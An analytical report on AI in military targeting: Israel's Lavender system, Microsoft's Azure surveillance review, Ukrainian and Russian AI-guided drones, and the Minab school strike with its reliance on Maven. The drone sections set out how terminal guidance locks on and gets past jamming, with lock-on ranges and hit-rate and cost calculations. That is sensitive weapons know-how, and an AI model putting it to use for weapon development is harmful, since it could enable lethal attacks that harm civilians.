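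It also said that its procedures require it to assess each target individually for expected military advantage and civilian harm, using a variety of intelligence, and that it does not strike when the harm would be excessive. It said commanders base this judgment on what they know before a strike, not on the results, and choose munitions with nearby civilians in mind. According to its statement, unguided bombs are standard in developed militaries, its aircraft calculate the release point to make them precise, and a clear majority of its munitions are guided. It rejected "any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes."

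In its reply, the military disputes that AI picked out militants, that officers could skip verification, and that fixed casualty limits replaced individual judgement. But much of the reply describes what the rules require, while the officers described what they did. An officer could have been ordered to verify each target independently and still have checked one by listening to a voice for 20 seconds. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

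The military's denial that any AI system predicts who is a terrorist is the hardest part to accept. In a 2023 lecture, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, identified as "Col. Yoav", described a machine-learning tool for finding "new terrorists". He said that staff ranked its results and set a threshold, that the army had used it in Gaza in 2021, and that people make the final decisions. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or another built on the same technology. Ranking people by how likely they are to be militants is prediction in any ordinary sense, though the military may mean that a score doesn't "identify" anyone if it only informs an analyst. UPI (2024) reported that a few days after the investigation appeared, a military spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, publicly defended the use of Lavender in analysing intelligence on Hamas targets.

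The military did not say how many people were in the database, what any accuracy check found, how long analysts spent on each name or how often they rejected one. It denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes, but did not deny that it preferred to attack suspected militants there. Like the Pentagon, it has published no error rates from the war.

### Later evidence

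Human Rights Watch found a possible weakness in how the army estimated how many civilians were near a target. In May 2024 it discovered data that the military had apparently published by mistake in the source code of its evacuation website. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks, with population figures that matched a ten-year-old census. Journalists had described a military map, also of 620 sections, that used the locations of more than a million phones to show where people had left. After Israel cut off Gaza's electricity, a family whose phone battery had run out could look on such a map like one that had fled. Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the army used the published data, or document when and where it used any of the tools.

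In April 2025 The New York Times reported on a different use of AI, citing nine unnamed American and Israeli defence officials. In October 2023 Israel was searching for Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander. Officers used an AI audio tool on his intercepted calls and got an approximate location. Israel bombed the area on 31 October and killed him. Airwars, a London group that monitors civilian harm, counted more than 125 civilians killed.

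People had chosen Biari as a target before they used the AI tool, which only helped them find his approximate location (the "fix" step of the targeting cycle). So many others died because the army decided to bomb a crowded area without knowing exactly where he was. That kind of decision doesn't require AI. One of Abraham's sources said that on 17 October the army authorised the killing of about 300 civilians to reach another commander, Ayman Nofal, whom it had also located imprecisely.

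The casualty limits are better corroborated than Lavender's error rate. In December 2024 The New York Times reported, from its own interviews with soldiers and officials, that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian deaths in a strike. The military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules had changed after the attack but maintained that they were lawful.

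A later Israeli-made film, *NAZA*, uses conversations with 24 military or intelligence whistleblowers, according to CNA's *Israel army rejects testimonies in film about AI-powered killing in Gaza* (2026). The film protects their identities, so outsiders can't tell whether any had already spoken to +972. Refusenik's *Israeli Whistleblowers Expose the Machinery of Algorithmic Slaughter* (2026) reported on 5 December that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu was demanding criminal indictments, though Refusenik is an advocacy site and a weak source for this. +972 has kept its Lavender investigation online, and the military has not confirmed the investigation's central figures.

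### Cloud and AI suppliers

Lavender and the Gospel appear to be the army's own systems, and their descriptions fit conventional machine learning better than frontier language models. Palantir says Israel's systems are independent of its technology and predate the partnership it announced with Israel's defence ministry in 2024, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026). The American contribution of cloud storage and general AI services, such as translation, is better documented.

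In May 2025 Microsoft said that reviews had found no evidence that anyone had used its Azure cloud service or its AI to harm people in Gaza. In August The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, using a system that recorded millions of calls a day. Intelligence sources said officers had used the recordings to prepare airstrikes. Microsoft then hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate (Microsoft, 2025). IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* says the earlier review had cleared the company partly because "those who knew most told the least".

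On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's report. He said Microsoft had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The reason he gave was mass surveillance of civilians, not targeting.

Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, did not change those findings. To protect the customer's privacy, neither the company nor its lawyers looked at the stored data, so their inquiry could not establish whether the recordings contributed to any strike. Microsoft still supplies the ministry with software, cloud services and AI, including translation.

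Microsoft's cut-off may not have ended the surveillance. Sources told The Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Amazon did not respond to the newspaper. Amazon and Google both hold contracts under Nimbus, an Israeli government cloud programme that keeps official data in Israel, beyond the reach of foreign regulators.

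General-purpose AI can still affect who becomes a target. Heidy Khlaaf, quoted in AI Now Institute's *As Israel uses US-made AI models in war*, said reporting on Israel's use of such models was the first confirmation that commercial AI was "directly being used in warfare". The Associated Press has reported that mistranslation is one risk. If software mistranslates a phone call and another program uses the translation to score the caller, the analyst may see only the score.

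### The software or the casualty limits

Critics disagree about how much of the harm to attribute to AI. Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, interviewed in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), say that Lavender violates humanitarian law. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026), Ben Daniel argues that AI sped up the bombing and made it look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. RUSI, a London defence institute, judged in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that the evidence points to a preference for speed over accuracy, but that nobody can fully verify the claims without access to the systems.

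The timing suggests that policy caused much of the damage. By the end of the second week of the war, around the time the army reportedly approved Lavender's lists, the bodies of 1,903 children, about 1,000 women and 187 elderly men had already been counted in Gaza. In the first five days, half of all targets were power targets, a category officers had devised years before. On 9 October the military's chief spokesman said the emphasis was "on damage and not on accuracy".

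An example shows why the limits matter so much. Suppose the army bombs 100 people on a list, 10 of them listed by mistake, and each strike also kills five civilians. That makes 510 civilian deaths. A perfect list would prevent the 10 mistaken strikes and save 60 civilians, while keeping the faulty list but waiting to strike until each target was alone would save 500.

The software still bears some responsibility for civilian deaths because it increased the number of possible strikes. B. said the army hadn't known who the junior operatives were, so without Lavender it could not have attacked nearly as many of them at home. Commanders decided to pursue junior members and set the number of civilians they were willing to kill. But those limits applied to an estimate of how many people were in the house, and Abraham reported that automated software got those estimates wrong. If it counted 10 people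 in a house that held 20, a limit of 15 would not stop the strike.

Neustein (2026) argues in *On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza* that Lavender became inevitable in this war. Some automation probably was inevitable given the amount of data, but the way the army used Lavender was not. According to E., the army stopped bombing junior militants en masse mainly to save munitions, and other sources mentioned American pressure. Commanders could evidently do without these strikes when they had a reason to.

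The army probably had time for better checks as well. Checking all 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, and 37,000 hours at an hour each. Working eight-hour days, 300 analysts could finish the longer checks in a little over two weeks. Kochavi had said that the army's targeting centre employed hundreds of people. Those employees had other work, and experiments on automation bias suggest that an extra hour might not catch every mistake. But a low-ranking militant asleep at home is seldom an urgent target, and an hour is long enough to find out whether someone else has his phone.

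## Combat data and recovered weapons from Ukraine and Russia

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, both armies have started using AI to find targets in drone video and to steer drones through radio jamming. There is more evidence about this than about AI use in Gaza, because Ukraine's government publishes figures, companies advertise hit rates, reporters have watched pilots at work, and each side takes apart the other's drones. However, most of the public evidence comes from Ukraine and its suppliers, including much of what outsiders know about Russian systems.

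### Delta, GIS Arta and Kropyva

Delta is Ukraine's shared digital map of the battlefield. Volunteers began it in 2016 to help soldiers in the Donbas see what was in front of them, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026). It now combines drone video, commercial satellite images, acoustic sensors, allied intelligence and reports that civilians send through chatbots. NATO Allied Command Transformation says Delta has more than 200,000 users. Delta resembles the American Maven system in some ways, but it grew one application at a time to meet the needs of frontline units.

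GIS Arta and Kropyva mainly serve the artillery. When an observer marks a target, GIS Arta passes it to guns that are in range, and Kropyva gives crews a map and helps them calculate their aim. The Australian Army Research Centre cites the nickname "Uber for Artillery" and describes an add-on that marks whatever is at the centre of a drone's viewfinder as a target on Kropyva's map. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) classes both as AI decision-support systems. The AI label may be too generous, since matching a target to the nearest free gun requires only some geometry and an up-to-date list of guns, not machine learning.

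AI has a clearer role in analysing video. In 2025 Deputy Defence Minister Yurii Myronenko said that fixed-wing drones along the front produced more than 50,000 video streams a month (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, *Over 50,000 video streams monthly*, 2025). By August 2026 the system was processing more than 100,000, according to the ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*.

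According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study based on dozens of interviews, software ranks live streams that show fighting or moving vehicles above those that show empty fields. Staff watch the streams and log what they see, and the entries appear on Delta's map. At the time of the study, people still identified most objects themselves. The team saved its most resource-intensive analysis for blurred or high-altitude footage, because people could already see the objects in clearer video.

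The ministry now says that AI detects 70 per cent of all enemy targets in real time. That figure doesn't count false alarms, such as tractors marked as armoured vehicles. The ministry's developers keep a separate set of test images, including camouflaged tanks, partly to measure such mistakes, but its announcement gives no false-alarm rate. CSIS reports a false-alarm rate of 1.6 per cent for Zvook, a network of microphones that recognises drones and missiles by their sound. False detections in drone video could be more serious because they could lead to a strike, while a false alarm from Zvook prompts someone to look at the sky.

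Ukraine also lets companies train AI on its combat data. Avengers Labs, a ministry platform, has 5 million labelled frames. Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster, built a separate platform, the Brave1 Dataroom, with Palantir. Digital State's *Ukraine Launches Brave1 Dataroom with Palantir to Train AI Models* says it began with visual and thermal images of aerial targets. More than 100 companies were training models there in 2026, according to dev.ua's *In the joint project of Palantir and the Ministry of Defense*. The first aim is to help interceptor drones find and hit Shaheds, the Iranian-designed attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. Brave1 plans to extend the Dataroom to other kinds of autonomy, Military Times' *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (2026) reports. But a Shahed has nobody aboard and doesn't look much like anything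 else in the sky, so success against Shaheds would be poor evidence that software can tell a soldier's car from a farmer's.

### How terminal guidance works

Many small attack drones at the front are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which pilots steer by watching the camera feed through goggles. This requires a radio link, which a jammer can drown out with noise. Russian units place portable jammers, each covering 200 to 300 metres, around valuable equipment, so a pilot can fly a drone for miles and lose it in the last few seconds. Hills, buildings and the curve of the Earth can also cut the link, and Ukrainian jammers often interfere with Ukrainian drones.

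Terminal guidance lets the drone finish the attack without the link. CSIS and The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describe several similar products, which work roughly like this:

1. The pilot flies the drone towards the target area by hand and finds a target in the video.
2. The pilot places a cursor over it, and a small window shows a close-up.
3. The pilot flips a switch to lock on.
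4. One program follows the object from frame to frame while another adjusts the drone's flight to keep it heading there.
5. If the link fails, the drone continues its dive. If the link holds, the pilot may be able to correct the aim or take back control.

The pilot has to lock on to the target before the drone comes within the jammer's range. NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company, increased the lock-on range of its Underdog module from 400 metres to 2,000 by the summer of 2025. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 400 metres in about 14 seconds and 2,000 metres in 72. The longer range lets drones defeat more jammers, but it also lengthens the time in which nobody can call off the drone if, for example, a bus pulls up beside the target.

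This kind of software can attack a target without identifying it. During a NORDA test that The New York Times watched, the drone repeatedly chased a moving car while the pilot kept his hands off the controls. When he turned the drone around, the cursor briefly showed that he could lock on to the van he was sitting in.

A drone that chooses its own target also needs computer vision trained to recognise types of object, and instructions about which types to attack. The ministry describes this as one of two common uses of models trained on its data. An operator assigns the drone an area, and the drone finds a target there and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (Konyk, 2026) describes mid-range drones that navigate by comparing camera images with stored satellite pictures, then lock on automatically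 when they recognise designated equipment. Such a drone meets the American definition of an autonomous weapon if "designated" means any Russian radar in the area, but probably not if it means one particular radar that an officer picked beforehand.

Danylo Tsvyok, who runs the ministry's AI centre, said in a June 2026 interview that under Ukraine's current approach, AI recommends and a person decides (LB.ua's *The question is not how to achieve 100% autonomy* (2026)). He made an exception for a gun turret facing a direction from which only the enemy could come. The ministry and Tsvyok may be describing different weapons, but neither has said how often Ukrainian drones choose their own targets.

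### Hit rates and drones per hit

Front-line operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap FPV drones usually succeed only 10 to 15 per cent of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots reach only 30 to 50 per cent. According to CSIS, autonomous guidance raises the success rate from around 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent. These figures are estimates from interviews with officers and manufacturers, not mission logs, and they are only roughly consistent. CSIS also says that guidance makes success three to four times as likely, which fits a starting rate of 20 per cent, but starting from 10 per cent it would be seven to eight times as likely.

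Kirichenko (2025) gives a smaller gain, from 30–50 per cent to around 80. Manufacturers' figures are similar. A sales pamphlet for the Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, claims a direct-hit rate of over 70 per cent, according to DroneXL (2026). RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, reports that the first ten test launches with a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law all hit. The result is promising, but a module with a true hit rate of 75 per cent would score ten hits in about one of every 18 ten-launch tests.

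Some of the people using these weapons are less impressed. A captain in Ukraine's 13th Khartia Brigade and other technicians told The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. A pilot named Bohdan told Euromaidan Press that the AI targeting system his unit had tested was "still raw, unfinished tech" and performed badly against vehicles on uneven ground.

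The table shows what CSIS's rates would mean, using the midpoint of each range. It assumes a drone costs $500 and guidance adds $100, the top of CSIS's price range for The Fourth Law's module.

| Type of mission | Hit rate | Drones launched per 100 hits | Drones for a 90% chance of at least one hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pilot, no guidance | 15% | 667 | 15 | $3,333 |
| Highly skilled pilot, no guidance | 40% | 250 | 5 | $1,250 |
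| With terminal guidance | 75% | 133 | 2 | $800 |

Guidance saves 534 drones per 100 hits compared with ordinary pilots, but only 117 compared with highly skilled ones. Its main benefit may therefore be that it makes novices useful. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use autonomous features in anything from 30 minutes to a day, and Ukraine has fewer people to spare than Russia. (The numbers for a 90 per cent chance also assume that each drone succeeds or fails independently. One good jammer could bring down all 15.)

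The gain also depends on whether the hit rate covers all launches or only flights that reach lock-on. If 40 of every 100 drones crash or get shot down before the pilot can lock on, an 80 per cent hit rate after lock-on means only 48 hits per 100 launches, not much better than a skilled pilot. It is unclear which flights any of the published figures include. A hit also may not destroy anything. The New York Times described a Bumblebee that struck a warehouse after jamming had defeated two ordinary drones, but it was unclear whether the explosion harmed anyone inside.

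Even so, armies don't usually keep buying large numbers of a device that doesn't work. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it produced that year. The Institute for the Study of War published *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* in June 2025, but by the end of that year NORDA alone had supplied more than 50,000 modules. In *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, Axe (2026) reported that AI guidance had since spread to the fixed-wing drones that attack Russian supply convoys.

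It is harder to say how much this has changed the war. In August 2025 Ukraine's defence minister said that his forces used Delta to destroy more than 2,000 targets a day, according to Janes. A later ministry headline reported more than 6,600 hits a day, but by then Ukraine also had more drones and more complete records, and a hit may not destroy the target. Tsvyok said in June 2026 that his centre was still working out how to measure AI's contribution.

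### AI processors in Russian drones

The best-documented Russian case is the V2U, an attack drone that Ukraine's military intelligence took apart and described in June 2025. According to *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025), its computer is a Chinese Leetop A203 containing an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small processor for running AI programs. Ukrainian intelligence said the drone could search for and select targets on its own. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) called it a significant step forward "if these reports are true".

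Finding a Jetson processor in a drone doesn't show whether the drone chose its own targets, because the same processor could be used to compare the ground with stored maps or follow a target that a pilot has chosen. To find out how it was used, investigators would need the software or a record of the drone's decisions in flight.

The accounts of the V2U's radio equipment also conflict. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (April 2026) concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat, partly because intercepted V2Us lacked the parts an operator would need to control them. But Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* describes a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator, and Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* reports that Ukrainian intelligence indicated a pilot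 could fly the V2U. Russia may have built several versions. BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* reports that Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian defence consultant, examined a Russian AI drone that neither sent nor received signals. The lack of a radio link is stronger evidence of independence than a processor, since nobody could have steered the drone in flight, but it could still have been flying to coordinates that someone entered before launch.

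CSIS also bases its case on the drones' behaviour, saying that V2Us have flown through jamming, selected targets independently and used visual markings to coordinate in groups. This evidence and the missing radio parts make it more likely than not that some V2Us choose their own targets. How well they choose is unknown. Calibre Defence points out that a tank is easy to recognise, but both armies move troops in civilian vehicles, which software would struggle to identify as military unless it saw soldiers getting in.

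Other Russian drones appear to use more limited AI. Ukrainian intelligence also found a Jetson in a version of the Shahed. United24 Media's *Russia deploys upgraded Shahed drones with Nvidia AI and Western tech* says only that the Jetson "is believed to" allow target recognition and terminal guidance. Shevchuk's *Russia is deploying new ‘Geran-Siker’ drones* describes a module for the Geran, Russia's version of the Shahed, that keeps tracking a locked target after the operator loses contact, as Ukraine's Underdog does.

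Ukraine wants tighter sanctions, which gives it a reason to publicise Western chips in Russian weapons. But evidence of Russia's use of AI also comes from Conflict Armament Research, a private arms-investigation firm that examined downed Russian drones and found that Russia is adopting AI-enhanced weapons. Russian specialists have also taken apart a Bumblebee drone and reported that its electronics matched those of the world's leading manufacturers.

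CSIS counted 705 parts useful for AI in Russian drones. American companies accounted for 57 per cent of the processors and 69 per cent of the memory, while Chinese companies accounted for less than 9 per cent of all the parts. Militarnyi reported in a headline that most of the components in one drone, the V2U, were made in China. Both can be right, because CSIS counted only AI-related parts, covered many drones, and sorted the parts by where the company has its headquarters. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware, for its article *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*, that it doesn't sell the Jetson Orin modules in Russia and would cut off any distributor that broke US export controls.

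Russia has done this without competing in frontier AI. According to CSIS, it adapts freely downloadable foreign models, such as Meta's Llama and China's Qwen and DeepSeek, and concentrates on practical uses. Ukraine's developers also favour small models that run on cheap chips. Keeping a rival away from the frontier would therefore not prevent it from building this kind of weapon.

### Claims of a first autonomous killing

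In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported on the retreat of forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar in Libya the year before. It wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish attack drone, had hunted down their convoys. The panel added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

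The panel did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. The word "or" left open which weapons had struck the convoys, and the statement about programming described what the weapon could do, without evidence that anyone had used that ability in a particular attack. *New Scientist* then reported that drones "may have" attacked people autonomously for the first time. Other outlets dropped the "may" and reported that a drone had hunted down a human without orders. The manufacturer, STM, said that the Kargu-2 could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. STM had its reputation to protect, but nobody has published flight data that would settle the question.

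Two more claims appeared in 2026. In June a Ukrainian manufacturer said that two years earlier, ten of its quadcopters had flown towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and had killed two Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), which relays the story from *New Scientist*, describes the flight as a one-off test. The manufacturer was in a position to know, and its claim is much more specific than the UN panel's, but it is one company's account of its own product.

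The other case is a Russian strike on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), summarising The New York Times, says that an experimental AI system entirely guided the drone. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia inflicted without a human in the loop. But CSIS had written in April that Russia kept using the V2U despite civilian casualties, so these may only be the first such deaths that investigators have documented.

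The Insider gives a fuller account of the attack, drawing on Ukrainian officials and specialists, some of whom examined the wreckage. Operators sent the drone to a petrol station. It chose a target there by itself in the last part of the flight, reportedly because its developers had trained it to recognise propane tanks. It failed to get around a nearby building and exploded short of the tanks.

People therefore chose to attack the petrol station, and the software selected which part of it to hit. A petrol station is normally a civilian object, though it can become a lawful target if it supplies an army. The software failed at steering, and better software might have reached the propane and killed more people.

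### Civilian harm

The hit rates measure only whether a drone reached the object that a pilot or a program had chosen, not whether it harmed civilians. A guided drone that struck a family's car would count as a success. ZIR, a Ukrainian system, includes civilian cars and minivans among the target types it can recognise. That is understandable when soldiers drive them, but recognising a minivan doesn't show who is inside.

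Terminal guidance could reduce civilian harm, because fewer drones would lose their signal and crash somewhere unintended. It could also increase the harm by bringing more targets within reach and removing the pilot's chance to abort. The available figures are not enough to determine which effect is larger. DevDroid, a Ukrainian company whose machine guns use AI to detect and track people, told the BBC that it does not offer automatic firing because the software might shoot Ukrainian soldiers. Software that can't reliably distinguish between the two armies would probably have even more trouble recognizing a soldier trying to surrender.

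Ukraine could measure some of this harm. Reconnaissance drones often film strikes from above, as one did when the Bumblebee hit the warehouse, and the ministry already employs people to label military equipment in such footage. These workers could review a random sample of strikes, with and without AI guidance, and record how many hit a civilian vehicle or had a bystander in view. Russia could do the same with its own recordings. Aerial footage would miss people indoors, so the count would be a minimum.

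## Investigations of strikes and counts of civilian harm

On 28 February 2026, the first morning of the war with Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a girls' primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Critics soon blamed AI, while officials blamed human error. The Pentagon was still withholding its report in October, but reporters and UN investigators have worked out much of what went wrong.

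### How the school became a target

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, in a building that had once belonged to the base. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound. By 2016 a fence separated the school from the base, and The New York Times (2026) found that the watchtowers near the building were gone, the school had three public entrances, and its walls were painted blue and pink. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016, and reports that a play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017. The school had also been online for years, according to *When Intelligence Fails*, Just Security's legal analysis of the strike.

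An American intelligence analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a digital tool that was not linked to the database the military uses to develop targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, describes that database as a 1980s system that still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

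The imagery used for the target was reportedly seven years old. If so, its age doesn't fully explain the mistake, because an image from 2019 would already have shown the fence, the play area and the separate entrances. Whoever looked at it would have either missed these features or trusted the label more than the image.

The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs the database, sent Central Command the building's entry with a code that marked it as military, and officers there used the entry to produce coordinates for a strike. When the agency's data are old, intelligence officers should check them against newer images. Military lawyers also review targets, but a lawyer who reads that a building is part of a naval base has little reason to object.

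Central Command had other chances to catch the error. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officials bypassed them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Target vetting, an optional procedure, also checks the intelligence behind a target, but it's unclear whether anyone used it for the first day's strikes. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it at the start of a campaign would be unthinkable.

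In September, US officials told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence on targets. China's state broadcaster, CCTV, summarised the account in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026).

This is hard to reconcile with CNN's report. If the platform with the warnings was Maven, the software did flag old data and people ignored the warnings, which would be a failure of discipline. If it was a different program, people ignored the warnings they had while relying on Maven to provide others, which would be a failure both of discipline and of understanding what the software did.

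The missiles hit during lessons, when between 170 and 264 pupils were present. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) reports that the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of independent experts, counted seven detonation points across the school and the base. The mission found that the first munition to hit the school struck the lower floor and the second, shortly afterwards, struck the upper floor, where children had moved. Just Security counts three missiles, and reports that the principal had moved pupils to a prayer room and called their parents before the second missile hit that room. Only the Pentagon's inquiry can answer whether anyone at Central Command knew the result of the first strike before the next one.

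The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. Weapons specialists identified Tomahawks, and the United States is the only country in the war known to use them. But one widely shared video shows a Tomahawk hitting the neighbouring base, not the school.

### Human error or reliance on software

On 11 March The New York Times reported that the military's investigation had preliminarily found that the United States was responsible and had made a targeting mistake based on outdated data. Officials had considered whether AI models or other software were to blame, but they thought it unlikely and described the mistake as a common human error.

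A week later, Albergotti (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, citing former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign. They said the base was probably a deliberate target, on a list that the United States had built up over decades. Reviewers recheck such targets in the last day or two before a strike. If something looks odd, they can ask for computer vision to compare old and new satellite images. This order seems backwards, because software that is good at spotting changes is used only after a person has noticed something.

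Bloomberg's September account of the unreleased Pentagon review was different. As CCTV summarised it, investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and too much reliance on AI. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

The September account probably deserves more weight, because the March findings were preliminary and investigators had six more months to interview people. But it still comes from unnamed officials describing a document the public can't read. The two accounts also conflict less than they appear to. People, not Maven, had wrongly labelled the building or failed to relabel it. Relying on Maven to find the mistake was also a human error, a case of automation bias. An official could therefore truthfully say in March that the technology hadn't malfunctioned, and another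 could say in September that trust in it had contributed.

The United States has made this mistake without AI. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps to identify a building in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. It was the Chinese embassy, and the bombing killed three people. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had checked the site, much as Central Command's staff reportedly assumed that Maven would. So the Minab strike could have happened without Maven, but nobody outside the military can tell whether staff would have checked more carefully if they hadn't had it.

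Palantir's reply is reasonable about the data, which belongs to the government, but less convincing about the product. A targeting platform can display the age of each record beside the target, and a supplier can make sure users know which checks the software doesn't perform. The military shares responsibility for informing users, since it trains them and decides what to buy.

A stronger claim about AI's role has less evidence behind it. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. This could mean that Maven identified the building from new data or only that it ranked an existing database entry. The second reading fits the rest of the evidence better. David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed that a person made the final decision. He is probably right,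 but his statement would also be true if that person approved the target without checking it.

### The death toll

Published death tolls range from about 150 to 182. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the prosecutor in Minab counted 156 deaths and the UN mission counted 157. The higher figures, including one reported in AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), come from Iranian officials and state media.

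| Who gave the figure | People killed | Children among them | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 | Shalev |
| UN mission | 157 | 123 | Shalev |
| Iranian state media | 168 | most | AP |
| Iranian officials, by 11 March | at least 175 | most | The New York Times |
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 | The New Arab |

The number 168 appears both as the total and as the number of children, so someone has probably misreported it. The UN count looks the most reliable, partly because it doesn't depend solely on the Iranian government, but it isn't exact. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), a UN News article, puts it at "more than 150" people, about 120 of them children. Iran left nearly three dozen of the mission's requests for information unanswered, and an internet shutdown made its work harder.

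### What the United States has acknowledged

President Trump first blamed Iran, telling reporters on 7 March that Iranian munitions were "very inaccurate". Two days later, when a reporter asked why nobody else in his administration was blaming Iran, he answered that he didn't know enough about it and would accept the investigation's findings. On 19 May Admiral Cooper went further than any other official by saying that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

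An unnamed US official told AP (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that something had struck the school site. The Pentagon gave the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command, who submitted a first version in April, according to lawmakers cited by Egypt Independent. Central Command then held on to it. An official quoted by KEYT said the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps, which needed more study. That is plausible given the history of the database, but the Pentagon could still have admitted responsibility in the meantime.

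In July members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff not to expect a release until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The Pentagon's report had been almost finished for months.

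On 17 September the UN mission reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The finding covered the Minab strike and another the same day on a sports complex in Lamerd, which killed 22 people. Central Command denies responsibility for the Lamerd strike. The mission also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity against its own people.

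The mission found that the school building was "the intended point of impact". That rules out a stray missile but doesn't show that anyone knew the building was a school. A planner who believed the old label would have aimed at the same spot. The mission argues that US forces acted recklessly, according to Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026).

Just Security reached a different view of the criminal law from the preliminary findings. It argued that the strike broke the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, because the building was fixed, the Americans could photograph it at will, and its use had changed a decade earlier. But under the International Criminal Court's treaty, which the United States has not joined, a war crime of this type requires intent and knowledge, so even gross negligence isn't enough. A court-martial for dereliction of duty seemed more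 realistic than a war crimes prosecution.

CNN's later report of bypassed warnings strengthens the case for recklessness, though how much depends on what the warnings contained. A warning that this particular building might now be a school would be very damaging. If a general warning appeared beside thousands of old records, bypassing it would show that commanders accepted a general risk, which is still serious but much harder to attribute to one person. Time pressure is a weak excuse in either case, since the Pentagon said the campaign followed months of planning.

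### Changes since the strike

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military also uses more publicly available information and has tightened its rules for refreshing old targets before a strike.

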